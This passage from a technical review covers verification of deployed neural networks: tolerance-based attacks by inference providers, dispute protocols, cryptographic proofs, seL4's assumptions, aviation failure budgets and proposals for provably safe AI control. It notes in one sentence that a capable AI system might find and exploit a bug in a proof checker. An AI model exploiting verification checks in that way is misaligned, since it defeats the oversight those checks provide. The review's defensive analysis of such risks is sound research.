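### What an attacker can do within the tolerance

A provider could deliberately alter the calculation while staying within the tolerance. *TAO*, which sets a separate tolerance for each operation, tested this by searching for small changes to the intermediate results that would produce a chosen wrong answer. It compared three kinds of tolerance: the worst-case rounding bound, a tighter bound that holds with at least 99.93% probability, and three times the largest differences measured between four types of GPU. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The ranges cover wrong answers that started at different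 distances behind the correct one.

| Tolerance | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-8B | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 6.4–12.6% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |
| Measured differences × 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bound with the firmest mathematical basis was the least secure because it allows errors far larger than those that occur in practice. The measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models and caused no false alarms on 1,000 honestly executed inputs, but they could reject an honest provider that uses an untested type of GPU.

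The zeros in the last row also don't cover near-ties, because most of the wrong answers in the test started far behind the leading one. Under the measured tolerance, even the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B reduced the logit gap by about 2 on average, which would be enough to replace the top token with a close second.

### Settling disputes

If a provider and a checker disagree, a third party can settle the dispute without running the whole model. In *TAO*, the provider publishes a cryptographic hash of the model, input and output, and the result stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. This adds about 0.3% to the response time for Qwen3-8B. After a challenge, the provider divides the network into parts, and the challenger names the first part whose output differs too much. They repeat this within that part until a single operation remains.

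At that point both sides agree on the operation's inputs. A referee checks the output against the theoretical rounding bound. If the output is within the bound, a small committee runs the operation and votes according to the measured tolerance. The system therefore relies on somebody re-running the model and on most of the committee being honest.

*Verde* removes the tolerance by using RepOps, so honest parties always get the same bits. The customer gives the same job to two or more providers, and the correct result is accepted if at least one of them is honest. For a training job, the providers compare hashes of saved checkpoints to find the first training step on which they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. A referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. A provider that saves 20 checkpoints at every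 level of the search has to repeat less than 6% of the training.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the total cost, including the second provider and the slower kernels, is less than ten times the cost of running the job once. If all the providers are dishonest, the customer may still receive a wrong result.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check the answer without trusting anyone or running the model again. The provider first commits to the weights, then produces a proof that these weights and the given input lead to the stated output. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the weights.

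The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. In 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a program's execution takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system from the same year that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, and an earlier one, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. At 803 seconds per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days, though this may be an overestimate because one pass over the finished text could cover every token. Ong and colleagues describe the same 803 seconds as the time to check a proof rather than produce one, so comparisons based on these figures need care.

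These proofs also often cover a different network from the one that normally runs. Most of the systems need the calculation expressed as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so developers convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value as an integer with a fixed scale. *TAO* concludes that proving ordinary FP32 GPU kernels at scale is not yet practical. A valid proof therefore shows that the provider computed the fixed-point version correctly, but a robustness certificate for the floating-point model doesn't automatically apply to that version.

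In principle, a bit-exact verifier for integer networks could certify the same fixed-point network that the cryptographic proof covers. The two proofs together would show that the network has the required property and that the provider ran it. Both methods are currently too slow for large language models.

### Objections to determinism

A deterministic system can be reliably wrong. An extreme example is the network that Szász and colleagues built to be almost always wrong in one environment. But a fixed order makes a failure repeatable, so engineers can find its cause and confirm that a repair works. Attackers benefit too, because an exploit that works once will work every time under the same conditions. Developers still need to verify or test the behaviour, but their results then apply to every run of that setup.

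Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object that deterministic inference hides the range of behaviour that an evaluation should measure. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and one run per prompt shows only one of them. The researchers report that single-run tests underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail, and that they miss rare harmful answers. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and compare the results also performed worse under deterministic inference.

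Fixing the order of additions does not prevent a tester from sampling many answers, which is useful because a single greedy answer is a poor basis for judging a model. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 samples, a tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request and generates the random noise from it, so a tester can use 3,000 seeds to draw 3,000 samples. LMSYS says that each sample is repeatable, so a tester who finds a harmful answer can reproduce it exactly.

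Rounding differences are also a poor substitute for random sampling. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which a model completing a recipe assigns "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Sampling would choose each about half the time. With greedy decoding, the choice depends on rounding, which varies with batch size, so the frequencies reflect the server's traffic instead of the model's probabilities. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise. They accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and some audits, but think a stable distribution of answers is a better general goal.

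If there is enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average score, answer length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. Either way, tests still need to use the same kernels as the public service.

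## What a proof about a deployed model must assume

Reproducible kernels and checks on a provider's work bring a running model closer to the one in a proof, but the proof still describes a mathematical object rather than a physical chip. Engineers who verify other kinds of software handle the same problem by writing down what the proof assumes about the machine, then looking for other evidence that these assumptions hold.

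### The assumptions behind a verified operating system

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct.

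The project has since removed the compiler from this list for some types of processor, because an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the remaining assumptions, which include the following:

- The hardware behaves as its formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, including the code that manages caches.
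- Another 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel into memory correctly.
- Devices that can access memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.

If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies. The list of assumptions is still useful, because people can focus on a few specific items instead of reading many thousands of lines of code.

A similar list for a neural network on a GPU would be harder to check.

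| Assumption for seL4 | Counterpart for a neural network on a GPU |
|---|---|
| The processor follows its formal model | The matrix units follow a formal model, which researchers have had to infer from tests |
| The assembly code is correct | The chip maker's kernels add and round as the proof expects |
| The boot code loads the kernel correctly | Conversion and loading leave the verified weights in memory |
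| Devices do not overwrite the kernel | The GPU does not overwrite the host's memory, and other programs do not change the GPU's |
| None about the compiler, on some processors | The compiler preserves the network's answers on every input |

The fourth row also matters to seL4, because a GPU can access memory directly. The kernel's proof holds on a computer with such a device only if the device's driver is also verified. Lin and colleagues showed the danger on an ordinary computer by using corrupted GPU memory to take control of the host.

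Neural networks also lack a full specification. The designers of a kernel can define the correct result of every operation, but nobody can define the correct label for every possible photograph, so proofs about image classifiers cover narrower properties such as robustness. These properties concern lists of numbers, while users care about roads and aircraft. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. For example, a program may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but verifiers usually check every number in between, including values like 0.005 that represent neither answer. A proof about the network alone also does not cover the code that resizes an image or rescales its pixels before the network receives it.

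### From assumptions to probabilities

A proof that depends on assumptions can still limit the chance of failure. Let A mean that all the assumptions hold, and let V mean that the system violates the proved property. The proof rules out V whenever A holds, so

P(V) = P(V and A) + P(V and not A) = 0 + P(V and not A) ≤ P(not A).

The chance of a violation is therefore at most the chance that some assumption fails. That chance is at most the sum of the assumptions' individual chances of failing, even if the failures are related.

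Suppose, for illustration, that a computer has one undetected fault per million hours and that every other assumption holds. On a 10-hour flight, the chance of violating the proven property is at most about 1 in 100,000. A fleet of 1,000 such computers, each running for 5,000 hours a year, would have about five faults a year. There would probably be far fewer violations, because most bit flips in a network's weights do not change its answer.

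Proofs that allow for faults can lower the bound. Suppose bits in the stored weights flip independently, with an average of 0.001 flips between consecutive checks of the weights. An ordinary certificate could fail after any flip, and the probability of at least one flip is about 0.001. A certificate that tolerates one altered weight, like those of Zhang and colleagues, could fail only after at least two flips, and the probability of that is about 0.0000005, or 2,000 times lower.

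Some assumptions have no failure rate. If a proof misdescribes how a chip rounds, it is wrong about every chip of that type on every flight. An engineer can still assign a probability to this mistake, but that probability reflects how confident the engineer is in the description, not the share of flights that would be affected.

A fault rate also covers only faults that happen by chance, not those an attacker causes. The inequality still holds during an attack, but P(not A) may be close to 1. With error correction on, the Rowhammer attack by Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the card they tested, so a figure of one fault per million hours would not apply there. The bound for a certificate that tolerates one altered weight also assumed that flips were independent, but an attacker can choose which weights to change and when.

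### Failure budgets in aviation

Aviation engineers routinely work with such probabilities. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to be no more likely than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. Designers divide this limit among the aircraft's systems. A computer with the hypothetical rate of 10⁻⁶ faults per hour would exceed the limit for the whole aircraft a thousandfold if any fault could be catastrophic.

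The usual remedy is to add computers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the basic calculation for two components that fail independently. If each fails with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². For the two computers, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹². But if 1% of faults affect both computers, perhaps through a shared power supply, the chance is about 10⁻⁸, which is ten times the budget. Designers therefore try to avoid shared causes of failure. The Boeing 777's main flight computers, for example, use three different makes of processor.

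Redundancy works less well for neural networks. Running two copies of a network on different processors protects against a faulty chip, but if the network's certificate is false, both copies may make the same mistake. Different processors can also round differently, so the designer must either allow a tolerance when comparing their results or use arithmetic that gives identical bits on both.

Aviation rules require a stricter development process where a software error would do more harm. They do not normally assign a failure rate to software, because a programming error is present in every copy. In this process, developers break high-level requirements into detailed ones and show that the code meets each one. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, points out that this method may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

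SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee working on standards for machine learning since 2019, but the standards are unfinished. In August 2025, the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the committee's main standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists that standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with guidance on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

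The rules that would apply to manufacturers are also still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

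The general rules cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so a pilot may catch some errors. However, EASA warns that having a human in the loop is not enough on its own. Its framework also calls for robustness testing, monitoring in service and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. If regulators applied configuration control strictly to neural networks, a new kernel library or chip would count as a change that needs new evidence.

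Not every neural network is inherently nondeterministic, although EUROCAE describes AI systems as differing from other aircraft software in having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". An aircraft maker can fix the chip, kernels and batch size more easily than the operator of a public server can.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending this kind of assurance to AI that is more capable than people, arguing that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control it. Every powerful program would carry a proof that it meets a safety specification, and the hardware would not run programs without one.

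One proposal avoids much of the difficulty of verifying neural networks by not deploying them. A network would discover a useful method, and other AI tools would turn it into ordinary code with a proof. Its proponents consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily, and argue that a network's main advantage is in learning, not in running the finished method. If they are right, verified integer code would avoid the rounding problems of floating-point networks, but it would still depend on the memory and processor working correctly.

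Tegmark and Omohundro list the hardware as an open problem. Engineers would need to bound how far a physical device can depart from the computation that represents it. Devices would also need sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation and other signs of tampering, and would erase their cryptographic keys if they detected an attack. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. However, someone could deliberately trigger this defence to put the device out of service.

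Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic rather than absolute. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's preferred design, the framework can include neural networks that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that the system or its outputs are safe.

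They also explain what happens when the model may be wrong. If its chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and one step per second, this lower bound falls from 99.6% after an hour to 37% after about 11.6 days (a million steps). The true probability may be higher, but the proof cannot establish that. A system that runs for years needs either a far smaller ε or a way to detect errors and recover from them.

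Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware. They suggest building larger systems from simple verified components, such as sensors, memory and processors. Each component would have a proof based on physics and a way to reveal failure or tampering, but no such components exist for today's GPUs.

### Objections and replies

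Critics doubt that such proofs can establish much about real AI systems. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. It adds that if a proof treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, its conclusions are "completely irrelevant".

The point about size is correct for current verifiers that model the deployed arithmetic. The point about real numbers is too strong for honestly trained FP32 networks, since most of Murray's certificates remained valid after allowing for rounding. That second point is more convincing when the weights come from an untrusted source or the format has low precision.

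The speaker also objects that a world model does not remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, as the seL4 project does, but it is not evidence that they are true. The speaker recommends studying possible threats directly, but still supports formal verification as one method among several.

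*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that measurements of the real world are rarely accurate enough for strong proofs. In the discussion under the paper, Omohundro replied that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another participant answered that scientists usually connect one level of description to the next with measurements, not derivations.

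Engineers design computer chips so that small electrical differences do not change the value of a bit, which is why treating a chip as purely digital normally works. That assumption can still fail, as in Rowhammer, where repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in nearby rows.

Another objection in the same discussion is that a program might harm other systems, for example by sending an apparently innocent series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program could affect. Omohundro explained that the aim was to protect infrastructure, including software, cryptography and hardware, from attacks by AI, which is a narrower goal than proving that an AI system will always behave safely.

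The same difference appears in proposals for machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest the machines should require a proof that a design is safe for humans. According to the talk, such a proof is far beyond current biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give the more modest example of a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can check it without predicting the effects of every possible molecule.

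Computational difficulty is a weaker objection. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. But so is verifying ReLU networks, and tools still solve many useful cases. Omohundro reported in the discussion that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. AI has since reached that level, which makes finding proofs less of an obstacle, but this ability doesn't supply a specification or show that a chip matches its model.

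The implementation gap that Cordeiro and colleagues described in 2025 is a more immediate problem for neural networks, because it arises even when the specification is clear. They found that no single tool combined precise definitions, links to both the real-world problem and the implementation, checkable proofs, and support for training. Murray's rounding allowance and the shared definitions in *TorchLean* have since addressed parts of this gap, but neither covers a large language model running on production kernels.

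### Proofs about networks, programs and outputs

People disagree partly because they use "verified" to mean different things. A proof can be about the network's behaviour, the program that runs it, or a single output.

| Subject of the proof | Example of a proved statement | What else must hold in use |
|---|---|---|
| The network's behaviour | No change smaller than ε alters the class | The program, weights and chip stay within the differences that the proof allows |
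| The program | The machine code computes the specified network on every input | The chip follows its model, and memory keeps the program and weights intact |
| A single output | This argument proves the stated theorem | The checker works, and the theorem is the one the user meant |

The proofs in the first two rows complement each other. A verified program can correctly run a network that fails to detect pedestrians, and a certificate for a good network is of little use if the program computes a different function.

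A proof about behaviour can also come with a record that a separate program checks, so users do not have to trust a large and complicated verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this feature in the verifier Marabou. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. Another version uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. Neither version checks whether a particular chip runs the network correctly.

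### Checking an output

A correct check of a network's output will reject a wrong answer even if hardware noise caused the error, because the check does not depend on how the network produced the output. Suppose a network has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. Multiplying them confirms the answer. If a bit flip had changed 97 to 87, the product would have been 7,221 and the checker would have rejected the answer. Noise in the network can still waste time or prevent it from finding an answer.

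When a language model writes a mathematical proof for a proof assistant, the proof can be checked without trusting the hardware that ran the model. Different batch sizes may lead the model to write different proofs, and a faulty GPU may produce nonsense, but the checker tests every step of the text it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the checker for one proof language, Metamath, is only 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

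The checker also runs on hardware that can fail, and the risk of accepting a wrong answer grows when a network tries many candidates. Suppose that 1 candidate in a million is valid and that a hardware fault makes the checker accept 1 invalid candidate in a billion. Among a billion candidates, about 1,000 are valid and about 1 invalid candidate passes, so roughly 0.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. Checking the 1,001 accepted answers again on another machine would almost certainly remove the error. If both machines ran a checker with the same bug, however, the second check would not catch errors caused by that bug, which a capable AI system might find and exploit.

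The specification matters just as much. If the task had only required two whole numbers whose product was 8,051, the answer 1 and 8,051 would have passed. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what the user intended.

Aviation rules may use this distinction. EASA suggests that an AI tool an organisation uses in its work may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk. An engineer could therefore use an unreliable network to suggest a design if a separate process fully checks the result.

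Outputs that control a machine are harder to check, because their safety depends on the machine's surroundings. A checker could confirm that a planned path keeps a car two metres from every obstacle on its map, but a faulty sensor may leave a pedestrian off the map. The check must also finish before the car has to act, and the car needs a safe alternative if the plan fails the check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that test the world model's assumptions while the car is driving and switch to a backup system when those assumptions no longer hold.

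A chatbot's advice often has no suitable specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A checker can test a calculation or computer program within an answer, but it cannot certify that the whole answer is harmless until someone defines harm precisely enough to check.
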